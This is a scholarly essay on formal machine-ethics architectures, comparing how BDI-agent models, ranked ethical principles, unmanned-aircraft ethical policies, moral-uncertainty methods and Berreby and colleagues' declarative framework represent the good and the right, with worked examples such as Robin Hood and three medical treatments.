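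A BDI agent's "intentions" are the wrong kind for applying double effect, because they are actions the agent has already selected, and the principle is supposed to guide that selection. The definition of a principle does not include intentions as inputs. Desires are the nearest substitute, and a program could use them to reject an agent that wants the harm for its own sake. According to the encyclopedia, however, this is not what distinguishes double effect, since nearly everyone agrees that aiming at harm as an end is wrong. A terror bomber may regret the deaths and want only the enemy's surrender. To detect that he intends the deaths as a means, a program needs his plan, including how the deaths are meant to bring about the surrender.

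The condition on means also requires causal information. The 2016 model supplies some, because it describes each action by its conditions and consequences. In the Robin Hood program, giving makes the recipient rich and the giver poor. The program lists these two consequences separately and does not indicate whether one produces the other. If the consequences were "the pursuer leaves" and "the fugitive dies", the program could not check whether the death was a means. It also could not identify the death as a bad effect, because moral rules label actions and values, not consequences.

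Programs designed specifically for the doctrine of double effect test more than an action's consequences. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* treats intentions as crucial, independently of consequences. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021) assumes a utility function that measures how good states of the world or effects are. It also adds the condition that an agent whose action has bad effects would rather not be in a situation that calls for it. The survey *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes a program by Berreby and colleagues that rejects an action if it is intrinsically bad, if it causes a bad effect that leads to a good one, or if its overall effects are bad. The second test depends on an explicit model of causes.

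A duty-based principle can need causal information too. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), which puts Kant's formula of universal law into logic, includes causal laws because "causality is central to moral theory". One example is that falsely promising to repay money causes the speaker to have money to travel. Kant's test is whether a person could will that everyone act on the same policy. A program can hardly apply this test to a false promise without representing what the promise is supposed to achieve.

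Causal facts alone may not be enough, because philosophers disagree about which consequences count against the agent. Kant imagines that the victim has slipped out of the house unnoticed. If the householder says that the victim is not there, and the murderer leaves and then meets and kills him outside, Kant holds that the liar may justly be accused of causing the death. If the householder tells the truth and the victim dies, Kant calls the harm an accident. The householder's words contribute to a death in both cases, but Kant assigns responsibility only for the lie. A designer who wanted to represent his view would need a rule for assigning responsibility as well as a causal model.

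A utilitarian principle needs amounts and probabilities. Boissier and colleagues describe utilitarianism as aiming to maximise the sum of everyone's welfare. When the consequences are uncertain, the usual approach is to weight each possible outcome by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} \Pr(s \mid a) \sum_{i} u_i(s).$$

Here $\Pr(s \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $s$ if the agent does $a$, and $u_i(s)$ is the welfare of person $i$ in that outcome. An action passes if no other feasible action has a higher total.

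Some invented numbers can illustrate how the principle applies to the fugitive case. Suppose that telling the truth leads to the fugitive's death with probability 0.9 and leaves B unharmed. The pursuer believes a lie with probability 0.7, and otherwise finds the fugitive and kills both the fugitive and B. If B refuses to answer, B dies with probability 0.9 and the fugitive with probability 0.5. The expected number of deaths is then 0.9 for the truth, 0.6 for the lie and 1.4 for refusing. If only deaths matter and every death counts equally, only lying passes. If the pursuer believes the lie with probability 0.5 instead, the expected number of deaths for the lie rises to 1.0, and only the truth passes.

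These probabilities are also open to dispute in the original case. Timmermann cites the eighteenth-century theologian Johann David Michaelis, who recommended telling the truth because the murderer would take it for a lie. He also notes that the householder may be wrong about where the victim is, so a lie could send the murderer to the victim. These doubts don't change the moral labels on telling the truth, lying and refusing, but they can change which of them a utilitarian approves. In the invented example, adding a utilitarian principle to B's list would also make the ranking matter, since refusing would no longer pass every test.

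The utilitarian test compares each action with the alternatives. In the French article, Cointe and colleagues describe the theory of the right in general as comparative. They say that the orphan's theft of the apple stops being right if the orphan could get one honestly. But B's motivation and prohibition principles apply to each action separately, so the result for an action would be the same whatever else B could do.

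### Two definitions that disagree

Cointe and colleagues define the evaluation function, which applies the principles, as

$$EE : 2^{A_d} \times 2^{A_c} \times 2^{A_m} \times 2^{P} \to 2^{E}, \qquad E = A \times P \times \{\bot, \top\}.$$

The evaluation function receives the principles and the sets of desirable, feasible and moral actions. (The 2016 paper writes $A_p$ for the feasible actions in this definition, but $A_c$ elsewhere.) Each principle, however, takes beliefs, desires, moral rules and values as inputs, and the evaluation function doesn't receive these, so it can't pass them on. The French article keeps both definitions, so it has the same mismatch.

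The mismatch matters because the sets of actions alone cannot produce the table for the fugitive case. Lying and refusing are both feasible, and B desires neither. Both pass the motivation test, which an undesired action can pass only if a moral rule supports it. An agent that has only the sets can detect this support only by finding the action in the moral set $A_m$, so both actions must be there. Lying and refusing therefore belong to the same sets. A general principle that uses only those sets must give them the same verdict, but lying fails the prohibition principle and refusing passes it. Their verdicts also differ under double effect.

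The Robin Hood program avoids part of this problem by letting its principles use negative labels. An act passes the most demanding principle if it is "perfect", meaning that it is possible, desirable and moral, and is not also labelled "undesirable" or "immoral". The principle uses only labels produced by earlier steps and does not look up any moral rule. The immoral label supplies information that $A_m$ leaves out. As Boissier and colleagues explain, the program's other five principles also combine such labels. One accepts possible and moral acts that the agent does not want. None is double effect or utilitarianism, and Cointe and colleagues call the principles naive.

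Even so, this program would need changes to run the fugitive case. Telling the truth and lying each satisfy one of B's moral rules and break the other, so each would count as both moral and immoral, which the program's encoding does not allow.

Because a principle is defined in terms of beliefs, desires, moral rules and values, the agent can apply the prohibition test by searching the moral rules for one that forbids the action. But the theory of the right then works directly with the contents of the theory of the good, not just with its results. Given the moral rules, the beliefs and the necessary value supports, the agent could use a principle to compute the moral set, which would make the goodness process redundant. The principles would also depend on how the designer had written the rules. If the designer replaced the label "immoral" with several grades of wrongness, a principle that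 searched for "immoral" would have to change too. The designer could still store the two theories in separate places, but could not revise one without checking the other.

Even with this broader access, some principles lack information they need. The $V$ in the definition seems to stand for the names of values, since value supports have their own symbol, $VS$. If a moral rule condemned dishonesty in general, the value supports would be needed to identify which actions were dishonest. Moral rules and value supports also do not contain the causal order needed for double effect or the probabilities needed for a utilitarian principle.

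Cointe and colleagues could reply that this is too literal a reading of the formulas. They present the model as a "global scheme, composed of abstract functions, states and knowledge bases", which designers can implement in various ways. A designer could give the evaluation function more inputs, describe actions with causal links, or use a continuous degree of goodness instead of labels. Cointe and colleagues also acknowledge that ethical principles need a more precise definition to capture the range of philosophical theories. In the French article, they suggest enriching the model of action and adding reasoning about causes.

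This is a reasonable answer to the mismatch, which a designer could fix by changing one formula. It is less convincing as a defence of the separation, because the scheme does not specify what information passes between the two theories, and how separate they are depends on that. One possible repair is to have the theory of the good return a value for each effect of an action, while the agent's beliefs supply the causes and probabilities, which are neither good nor right in themselves. A utilitarian principle could then be applied without any moral rules as input. The doctrine of double effect would also need the agent's plan and a judgment on whether the act is bad in itself, which a list of effects cannot provide.

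## Ranking the principles to choose an action

Whatever information the ethical principles use, they leave the agent with a table of passes and fails. The agent still has to select an action, and the principles may disagree. In the 2016 model, the judgment function makes the selection:

$$J : 2^{E} \times 2^{\succ_e} \to 2^{A_r}.$$

This step takes the table and the agent's ranking of its principles, and returns a set of rightful actions. Cointe and colleagues implement it in the Robin Hood program with two rules. Suppose an action passes some principle. Under the first rule, something better exists if any action, directed at anyone, passes a principle that the agent prefers to that one. Under the second, the original action is rightful if the solver cannot derive that something better exists.

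When the agent has ranked all its principles, the two rules amount to a short procedure. The agent goes down the list until it reaches a principle that at least one action passes, and it keeps every action that passes that principle. If $T$ is the table and $p^*$ is the principle where the agent stops,

$$A_r = \{a : (a, p^*, \top) \in T\}.$$

If no available action satisfies a principle, the agent moves on to the next one as if that principle did not exist. This applies even to a prohibition at the top of the list.

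The principles below $p^*$ have no effect either, unless the designer adds a tie-break. Cointe and colleagues suggest a lexicographic one. If two actions tie on one principle, the agent compares them on the next, and so on. They use it in the fugitive case, where it selects refusing to answer over telling the truth, but the rules printed for the Robin Hood program do not include it.

### Robin Hood from beliefs to verdict

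Robin believes that Paul is the only poor person and that Prince John is rich. He wants to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich. According to his value supports, giving is generous, and stealing and taxing are not. His moral rule is that a generous act towards a poor person is moral. Giving to Paul is therefore the only moral action open to him, and he has no desire to do it.

The program tests Robin's options against six principles. The 2016 paper defines only the highest-ranked one, `perfAct`, which requires an action to be possible, desirable and moral, with no label to the contrary. The table's columns follow his ranking, from the most preferred principle to the least.

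| Action | perfAct | dutNR | desNR | dutFst | nR | desFst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give to Paul | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Give to Little John | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Give to Marian | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Give to Prince John | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Give to Peter | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
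| Steal from Little John | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Steal from Marian | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| Steal from Prince John | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Steal from Peter | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Court Marian | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Wait | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |

No action passes `perfAct`, because Robin does not want to do the only moral one. The program moves on to `dutNR`, and only giving to Paul passes it, so Robin gives to Paul. The result also includes the principle used to select the action, which gives Robin a short justification for his choice.

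Boissier and colleagues later described the other five principles in words. They say that `dutNR` accepts possible, moral but undesired actions, `desNR` accepts possible and desirable ones, and `dutFst` accepts possible and moral ones. All three also require that the action have no immoral consequences. They explain the ranking by saying that Robin would most like a perfect act, and otherwise would rather have no regrets about morals or desires than merely satisfy morals.

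Their descriptions of the last two principles do not fit the table. They say that `nR` accepts possible actions that are not undesirable and have no immoral consequences, and that `desFst` accepts possible actions that are not undesirable. Any action that passes `nR` should therefore pass `desFst`, but eight of the eleven actions pass `nR` and fail `desFst`. At least one of the descriptions must not match what the program does. This doesn't affect the verdict, since the program stops at `dutNR`.

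### Swapping two principles

Suppose Robin ranks `desNR` second and `dutNR` third, but keeps the same beliefs, desires, values and moral rules. This case is not in the paper, but the result follows from the published table. No action passes `perfAct`, so the program now stops at `desNR`, which three actions pass: stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian. These tie for first place, and giving to Paul is no longer rightful.

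A lexicographic tie-break would not help Robin choose among the three, because they have the same verdict in every column. None is moral by his theory of the good, and if the description of `desNR` is right, none is immoral either. Robin apparently has no rule against being ungenerous to the rich, although the program labels taxing Paul immoral.

The six principles have 720 possible orders. With the tie-break, 360 of them select giving to Paul and the other 360 produce the three-way tie. The result depends only on whether the highest-ranked of four principles concerns Robin's duty (`dutNR` or `dutFst`) or his desires (`desNR` or `desFst`).

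The model also allows a partial ranking, in which the agent has no preference between some of its principles. If Robin ranked `dutNR` and `desNR` equally, just below `perfAct`, the rules as printed would return both giving to Paul and the other three actions. The judgment function would narrow eleven options to four but leave the main conflict unresolved.

### Ties and dilemmas

Cointe and colleagues first describe a dilemma much as philosophers do, as a choice between two options, each supported by ethical reasons. The agent cannot do both and will regret either. In their own model, however, "dilemma" means only that a principle fails to indicate the best option.

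This thinner definition counts some choices that nobody would regret as dilemmas. An agent that has to hand out one of two identical loaves faces a dilemma if both options are acceptable under its principle. The definition also leaves out conflicts between principles, which the ranking is meant to settle. If telling the truth is best under one principle and lying is best under another, each principle gives a best option, so neither produces a dilemma.

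A tie-break can also remove a dilemma from the model without removing the conflict. For example, a lifeguard can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, a friend and a stranger. Saving either one passes all her moral principles. Her lowest-ranked principle is to do what she wants, and she wants to save her friend. The judgment function returns that rescue as the one rightful action, but the result doesn't record that she had an equally strong moral reason to save the stranger. An agent that owed the stranger's family an apology or an explanation would need that information.

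Boissier and colleagues say that people avoid failures of this kind because they rarely rely on a single ethical principle. This is plausible if the only difficulty is that one test is too coarse, but less plausible for the lifeguard, whose difficulty is that she can't save both people.

### What justifies the ranking

The ranking is hard to place in either of the classical theories. Robin's theory of the good stays the same when he reorders his principles, so the ranking isn't part of it. A theory of the right gives a criterion for right action, but each of his principles already does that, and the ranking determines which criterion he follows.

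Rawls ranked his principles of justice, with equal basic liberties first, and argued for the ranking from the same initial agreement that supported the principles. A list that places Kant's categorical imperative above a utilitarian test has no such common basis, because a Kantian thinks the utilitarian test is mistaken and would not rank it second. Rawls's example therefore doesn't show that such a list, taken as a whole, is a theory of the right.

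If a further principle justifies the order, someone can propose a rival principle that supports a different order, and the agent then needs to rank those two principles. Using one of the listed principles to choose the order does not help much. With a utilitarian principle, the agent would choose whichever order produced the most welfare, so that principle would determine the order even if it came last on the resulting list. Choosing the order that best promotes the agent's values has a similar effect, because it makes the ranking a means to the ends set by the theory of the good.

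Cointe and colleagues end this regress by treating the ranking as the agent's "ethical preferences". That is reasonable for a model meant to represent many ethical outlooks, but it gives "rightful" a weak sense, since an action is rightful only relative to an agent's ranking. The Robin who gives to Paul and the Robin who steals from Peter both act rightly by their own preferences.

Boissier and colleagues support giving agents several principles by citing the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who says people combine parts of several principles to find arguments for a view they already hold. But Haidt's claim also suggests a danger. A designer who already wants Robin to give to Paul can choose any of 360 orders of the principles and cite a principle as the reason.

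Another way to stop the regress is to let people outside the program decide. In *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, Nallur, Dennis and colleagues describe HERA, a system that implements several ethical principles and lets the user choose between them. Nallur objects that this does not indicate what a robot would do on its own when principles conflict. He sees no obvious algorithm for choosing, and proposes that the agent store the preferences of the people its decision affects and follow the principle they prefer in that kind of case.

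One example is a telepresence robot in elder care, whose camera lets relatives or carers be with a patient remotely. A carer may need to see the patient in the bedroom, where the patient expects privacy. Duty-based and utilitarian reasoning may lead to different decisions about turning the camera on. Medical experts and carers told researchers that measurable facts about the case determine which value should take precedence. If so, a single fixed ranking is too crude even within one care home. When the patient and the carer prefer different principles, the agent also needs a rule for whose preference counts, and choosing that rule raises the same ranking problem again.

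Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that eliciting values from stakeholders is not enough to guarantee that such a system is correct. Dennis's slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, illustrate the risk with a smart home that assigns 10 to people being safe, −1 to the lights being on and −1 to people leaving the house. The home applies a version of double effect that permits an action only if its consequences are positive on balance and the agent intends none of the negative ones.

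This home would not evacuate people during a fire. Evacuation has a clearly positive net value, so the obstacle seems to be the condition on intention. People become safe by leaving, and leaving has a negative value, so the home would have to intend something bad as a means to something good. Stakeholders could find each number and the principle sensible and still be appalled by the result.

### How much is at stake

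A strict ranking also ignores how much is at stake. Suppose an agent ranks a principle against lying above one of preventing harm. The agent will tell the truth whenever it can, whether a lie would spare someone a scratch or save a thousand lives. In Robin's case, the verdict would be the same if Paul needed one coin for a second loaf and the money stolen from Prince John could end a famine, as long as each action still passed and failed the same principles.

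This has two separate causes: a pass or a fail does not record how well an action does on a principle, and the ranking does not let a large advantage on a lower principle make up for a small disadvantage on a higher one. The quantitative extension that Cointe and colleagues planned could remove the first cause, but on its own it would give lower principles even less influence. With only passes and fails, actions often tie on the top principle, and lower principles then have some influence on the choice. If the top principle scored actions to three decimal places, ties would be rare and the lower principles would hardly ever matter.

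Some designers may want this rigidity for a rule against killing. It also makes the agent easier to predict, which is useful to engineers who need to certify it.

### Ethical policies for an unmanned aircraft

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) give a BDI agent an ethical policy. Their earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, defines a policy as an order over ethical concerns, such as "do not harm people" and "do not damage property". Each concern is a soft constraint, which the agent may violate when it has no better option.

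The agent controls an unmanned civilian aircraft. It normally uses plans that comply with the Rules of the Air, which Dennis and colleagues assume to be ethical. It asks a planner for new plans only when none is available or the current one isn't working. The planner labels each plan with the concerns it risks violating. In Dennis's summary of the method, the agent compares two plans by setting aside the violations they share. The plan whose worst remaining violation is less serious is better. If the worst remaining violations are equally serious, the plan with fewer violations is better.

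In one scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, lights line both edges, and an airport staff member has strayed onto the ground to the right. More serious concerns have higher numbers.

| Plan | Concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| Turn left | own aircraft (1), airport hardware (2) |
| Turn right | own aircraft (1), people (3) |
| Continue | manned aircraft (4) |

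The aircraft turns left, accepting two minor violations to avoid a serious one. In another scenario, it is low on fuel and must choose between a field with power lines, a field with people in it and an empty public road. The agent chooses the road. Landing on the road or among the power lines risks damaging critical infrastructure, but landing among the power lines also risks hitting an object and damaging the aircraft.

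Robin's ranking orders whole theories of the right, whereas under the policy the designer ranks possible wrongs. The program has a single criterion of right action, which is to choose the plan with the least serious violations, so the designer doesn't have to decide whether Kant should outrank Aquinas. The ranking of wrongs is also closer to a theory of the good, since it shows which outcomes are worse than others.

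Dennis presents the method as an implementation of prima facie duties. But Ross gave his duties no fixed order, because he thought the more pressing duty depends on the circumstances. The aircraft can have a different policy for each phase of flight, but the order is fixed within a phase.

The policy still needs justification, because the designers construct it outside the agent. Their general policy treats damage to the aircraft as more serious than damage to property. On the runway, they reverse this order without explanation, treating damage to airport hardware as more serious than damage to the aircraft. The reversal doesn't change the aircraft's choice there, but it could in another case.

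Dennis and colleagues used model checking, which searches all possible states of a program, to verify the agent's choices. In a scenario with an erratic intruder aircraft, they varied whether each avoidance plan succeeded or failed. They proved that whenever the agent violated a concern, all its untried plans violated something at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds. The 2016 article adds the qualification that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

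The proof shows only that the agent follows its policy, so it would also succeed if the policy were bad. The published code for the runway case illustrates this, because it lists the ranks in reverse, from 4 for the agent's own aircraft to 1 for the manned one. This is presumably a mistake, since the code for the intruder case matches the text. But under the paper's definition, an agent using these ranks would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and a proof that it had chosen its "most ethical" plan would still succeed.

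Policies of this kind are no more sensitive to the stakes than Robin's ranking. Dennis and colleagues consider only whether a plan violates a concern, not how severely, so a field with one person counts the same as a field with fifty. The comparison also leaves out probabilities, so a slight risk of hitting someone outweighs the near-certain destruction of an airport's lights.

The numbers also only order concerns within a single policy, so they can't be compared across policies. Dennis and colleagues describe an agent in two contexts at once. The concerns $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ have ranks 1 and 2 in one context, and $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_3$ have ranks 1 and 2 in the other. Both $\varphi_2$ and $\varphi_3$ have rank 2, but the agent has no information about which is worse.

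### Weighing theories by credence

A similar problem of comparison arises in the philosophy of moral uncertainty. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, ask how people should act when they do not know which moral theory is true. Instead of ranking the theories, they give each one a credence, a number from zero to one that represents how confident the person is in it. Each theory assesses the options by their choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing them. By default, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

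$$EC(a) = \sum_i C(T_i)\, CW_i(a).$$

$C(T_i)$ is the credence in theory $T_i$, and $CW_i(a)$ is the choiceworthiness of option $a$ according to that theory.

In their example, Alice has £20. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts, but does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she has a credence of 0.8 in a theory on which the dinner is better by 2 units, and 0.2 in a theory on which the nets are better by 100. The expected advantage is 1.6 for the dinner and 20 for the nets, so she should buy the nets. If she ranked the more probable theory first, she would go to the restaurant.

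This method accounts for the stakes only if both theories measure them in the same units. Many theories give at most the relative sizes of the differences between options. MacAskill and colleagues call this an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius. Multiplying all of such a theory's numbers by the same positive constant leaves its content unchanged. If Alice multiplies the second theory's numbers by 0.05, the nets lead by 5 units under that theory instead of 100. Their expected advantage falls to 1, and the dinner ranks first. Neither theory determines which constant is correct.

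Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison. MacAskill and colleagues hold that the right method depends on how much information the theories provide. If choiceworthiness is measurable and comparable across theories, people can maximise its expected value. For theories that provide interval scales with no common unit, they develop "variance voting", which first rescales each theory's scores so that all the theories have the same variance. If theories only put options in order, the problem resembles an election, with each theory's ranking as a ballot.

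The principles in the 2016 model provide even less information, since each only sorts the actions into two groups. Robin could still count each pass as a vote. If all six principles had equal weight, giving to Paul, stealing from Prince John, stealing from Peter and courting Marian would tie for first with three votes each. If a designer then added another principle with the same verdicts as `dutNR`, giving to Paul would win, even though the new principle contained no new moral idea. In a ranking of the principles, a duplicate at the bottom would change nothing.

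Maximising expected choiceworthiness has the opposite fault to a strict ranking, because very high stakes can dominate the result. If Alice had a credence of only 0.001 in a theory that counted a million units against the dinner, that theory would determine her choice. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and the book discusses it in part of a chapter.

Credences don't completely escape the regress either. Alice could doubt whether maximising expected choiceworthiness is the right response to her uncertainty, and would need a way to weigh that method against its rivals. MacAskill and colleagues largely set aside which credences people ought to have, so a designer who replaced Robin's ranking with credences, as some researchers have since done for agents that learn, would need another way to set them. Still, a credence is a claim about how likely a theory is to be true, so arguments for and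 against the theory bear on it directly. It is much less clear what would count as evidence that double effect should rank above the prohibition principle.

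## Two designs that put moral rules on different sides

A ranking of principles can use only the verdicts that those principles return. In the 2016 model, many of those verdicts depend on moral rules such as "don't lie", which Cointe and colleagues place in the theory of the good. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) instead places prohibitions in the theory of the right and keeps only values or rights in the theory of the good. The same French grant, for the ETHICAA project, funded both designs, and both groups used answer set programming.

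Berreby and colleagues objected to earlier programs in which the programmer had already supplied the moral answer. They cite a program by Pereira and colleagues that has a rule against intentional killing but needs the programmer to state whether each action is an intentional killing. Nothing in the program connects the action to the death, so every new case needs a new program. Berreby and colleagues wanted a program that could derive such facts from a description of events.

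### How the four models fit together

The framework has four parts, called models. The action model $A$ and the causal model $C$ describe events, while the models of the Good ($G$) and the Right ($R$) assess them:

$$F = \langle A, C, G, R \rangle.$$

The action model is a simulator that uses the event calculus, a logical notation for recording what happens at each moment and what is true as a result. The designer lists the facts that hold at the start and the events that can occur, with their preconditions and effects. Some events are actions, while others, such as the death of a patient who reacts badly to a drug, occur automatically as soon as their preconditions hold. The model simulates each action under consideration separately and records the events and facts over time.

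The causal model works out from this record what led to what. A fact is a consequence of an event that makes it true. An event is a consequence of a fact if the fact is one of its preconditions and the event then occurs. The program can follow these links back from a death, through the bad reaction, to the doctor's decision to give the drug.

The model of the Good labels events as good or bad, and the designer can base the labels on values or on rights. With values, an event is good if it displays a value, bad if it displays the opposite, and neutral otherwise. With rights, an event that involves people is bad if it violates the right in question and good otherwise.

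The model then gives each event a weight:

$$w(e) = \sum_{m \in G(e)} n\,t\,k_m \;-\; \sum_{m \in B(e)} n\,t\,k_m.$$

Here $n$ is the number of people the event involves, $t$ is the weight of the group they belong to, and $k_m$ is the importance of the value or right $m$. $G(e)$ and $B(e)$ are the values or rights with respect to which the event is good or bad. Berreby and colleagues suggest that saving children might count for more than saving adults, and the right to life for more than the right to property. The theory of the good therefore passes on how good or bad an event is, as an amount, which the 2016 model's set of moral actions cannot express.

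The model of the Right receives the causal record and, for tests that need them, the labels and weights from the model of the Good. It marks each action as permissible or impermissible under each moral theory. The result resembles the 2016 table of passes and fails, but the framework does not rank the theories. Berreby and colleagues deal only with assessing actions and leave open what the agent does with the verdicts.

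Because each model is a logic program, a programmer could merge all four into one. In *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d’évaluation d’actions selon différents principes éthiques*, an extended French version, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia say that this is practical only for small problems. Running the models in sequence, with each able to start from the previous one's conclusions, was 8 to 14 times faster on their examples. Fixed inputs and outputs also allow a programmer to replace one model with a different kind of program, such as a Bayesian process for finding causes. The later ACE framework, which Sarmiento and Bourgne (2022) use as an ethical supervisor, keeps separate action and causal models but puts the theory of the good and the theory of the right inside one ethical model.

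### Tests with and without a theory of the good

Five of the framework's eight tests are consequentialist. The most lenient rules out only actions that have bad consequences and no good ones. The principle of least bad consequence permits the action whose worst consequence is mildest. The test of benefits versus costs rules out an action if the weights of its consequences add up to a negative total. Act utilitarianism permits only the action with the highest such total.

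The program's version of rule utilitarianism groups actions under rules, adds up the totals of all the actions under each rule, and forbids those actions if the sum is negative. This is looser than the theory itself, which requires the best rules. The program checks only that a rule does at least as much good as harm, without comparing it with other rules.

The other three tests are deontological. For a code of conduct, Berreby and colleagues use a ban on killing, which takes one line:

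```
imp(conduct,A):-act(A),cons(S,A,T,kill(N,G)).
```

Under the code, an action is impermissible (`imp`) if its consequences (`cons`) include a killing. The program needs the causal model to find out whether anyone dies because of the action. But a purely deontological test like this one needs no model of the Good, because the line doesn't label consequences as good or bad or assign them weights. The number of deaths doesn't affect the verdict either, so a vaccine that saves a million people and kills one fails the test, just as a massacre does.

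The other purely deontological test represents Kant's formula that people should never treat others merely as a means. The designer lists the aims of each action, and an action fails if it leads to any event that involves people and is not on the list. Berreby and colleagues present this as one of many possible translations. It is a rough one, because a list of aims does not record whether someone is serving *merely* as a means. A treatment that cures 99 patients and has no effect on the hundredth fails, because leaving that patient unchanged is not a listed aim. A murder passes if the death is a listed aim and the act affects nobody else.

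### Double effect as a causal pattern

The doctrine of double effect needs both theories. Cointe and colleagues stipulate the doctrine's verdicts in the fugitive case, whereas Berreby and colleagues derive them from three rules, any of which can rule out an action.

An action fails if the model of the Good labels the action itself bad. It also fails if its total weight is negative, as in the test of benefits versus costs. The remaining rule looks for a causal pattern, in which the action $a$ leads to a bad event that in turn leads to a good one:

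$$a \to e_1 \to e_2, \qquad e_1 \text{ bad},\ e_2 \text{ good}.$$

This pattern covers two of the four traditional conditions, the one on intention and the one on means, because Berreby and colleagues treat an event as intended exactly when it is used as a means. This works for the terror bomber, who needs the civilian deaths to bring about the enemy's surrender, but not for a doctor who prescribes a risky drug in the hope that it will kill a patient he hates. If the death leads to nothing good and the drug does more good than harm overall, the framework permits the prescription. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that the framework handles intention only implicitly, and they planned to represent it directly.

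The pattern can also be too strict, because it matches whenever a good event follows from a bad one, even if the agent didn't want the good event. For example, if a patient dies of a side effect, his brother gives up smoking as a result, and health is one of the agent's values, the program classifies the death as a means to the brother's health. The problem is worse when the good consists of rights, because every later event that involves people and violates no right counts as good. If the designer included funerals among the possible events, any treatment that killed a patient would fail.

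Another limit of the causal model is that it treats an outcome as a consequence of an action whenever a chain of links connects them, even if the outcome would have happened anyway. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) added tests for this, including whether the outcome would still have occurred if the agent had acted differently and whether anything else could have led to it.

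### Three treatments for one disease

Berreby and colleagues demonstrate the 2017 framework with the example of a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a severe disease. The program simulates giving each treatment to a group of 100 patients. With one treatment, Gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients recover only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Unchanged | Sum for helpfulness | Sum for the right to life |
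|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | 65 | −5 | 60 |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

In one version, the doctor believes the good consists of helpfulness. Curing patients displays helpfulness, killing them displays its opposite, and leaving them unchanged displays neither. Every patient has a weight of 1, so the sum for each action is the number of patients cured minus the number killed. Act utilitarianism permits only Gamma.

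In the other version, the good consists of respect for the right to life, while the treatments, their effects and the eight tests stay the same. The 2017 paper does not give the sums for this version, but they follow from its rules. Every patient the treatment does not kill counts as good, so the sum for Alpha is 15 + 65 − 20 = 60. The same calculation gives 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, so act utilitarianism now permits only Alpha.

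The following table combines the published verdicts for both versions. An arrow marks a verdict that changes when the right to life replaces helpfulness.

| Test | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purely bad actions | pass | pass | pass |
| Least bad consequence | pass | fail | fail |
| Benefits versus costs | fail → pass | pass | pass |
| Act utilitarianism | fail → pass | fail | pass → fail |
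| Rule utilitarianism | pass | pass | pass |
| Code of conduct | fail | fail | fail |
| Kant's formula | fail | fail | fail |
| Double effect | fail → pass | pass | fail |

By this count, four of the 24 verdicts change. The six verdicts from the code of conduct and Kant's formula could not have changed, because those tests do not use the model of the Good.

Gamma fails double effect in both versions because its deaths supply the organs for its cures. If the same 50 patients recovered without transplants, Gamma would pass. Alpha's deaths lead to nothing good, so its verdict depends on the total, which is negative for helpfulness and positive for the right to life. (The printed code would not produce this result. The double-effect rule refers to the test of benefits versus costs as `benefitsCosts`, but the test's own label is `benCosts`. The names presumably matched in the version that Berreby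 and colleagues ran.)

Alpha kills more patients than it cures, but rule utilitarianism permits it even when the good is helpfulness. It does so because the doctor classes all three treatments under one rule, about giving "uncertain cures", and their sum is 20. If the doctor put Alpha under its own rule, rule utilitarianism would not permit it.

Berreby and colleagues describe the action and causal models as free of ethics, but the verdict on Gamma under double effect depends on a choice in the action model. In the program, a death leads automatically to a cure. In a hospital, a surgeon would have to decide to transplant the organs, and using the organs of a patient who has already died is not generally wrong. In the French version, giving Gamma means following a whole protocol that includes the transplants. This is a reasonable modelling choice, but it means the doctor's single decision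 cures some patients by killing others. If the transplants were a separate decision, the framework could not yet assess the whole plan, because it evaluates only one action per simulation.

The French version also specifies who is cured and who dies. It divides the disease into six variants, which the doctor cannot tell apart in advance. Gamma would directly cure the 20 patients whom Alpha would kill, and would kill the 15 whom Alpha would cure. The sums do not show this because they treat patients as interchangeable.

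### How much depends on the unchanged patients

The switch from Gamma to Alpha might seem to come from the idea of rights, but it depends heavily on how the program counts the patients whom a treatment leaves ill. Suppose that a cure counts as 1, a death as −1 and an unchanged patient as $u$. The sums are then:

$$\text{Alpha} = -5 + 65u, \qquad \text{Beta} = 5 + 45u, \qquad \text{Gamma} = 20 + 20u.$$

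These are the sums for helpfulness when $u = 0$ and for the right to life when $u = 1$. Gamma has the highest total until $u$ reaches 5/9 (about 0.56), Alpha has the highest above that, and Beta never does. The other two verdicts change at a much smaller $u$, because Alpha's total stops being negative once $u$ reaches 1/13 (about 0.08). So if a designer gave a patient left alive but ill even a tenth of the credit for a cure, Alpha would pass both benefits versus costs and double effect.

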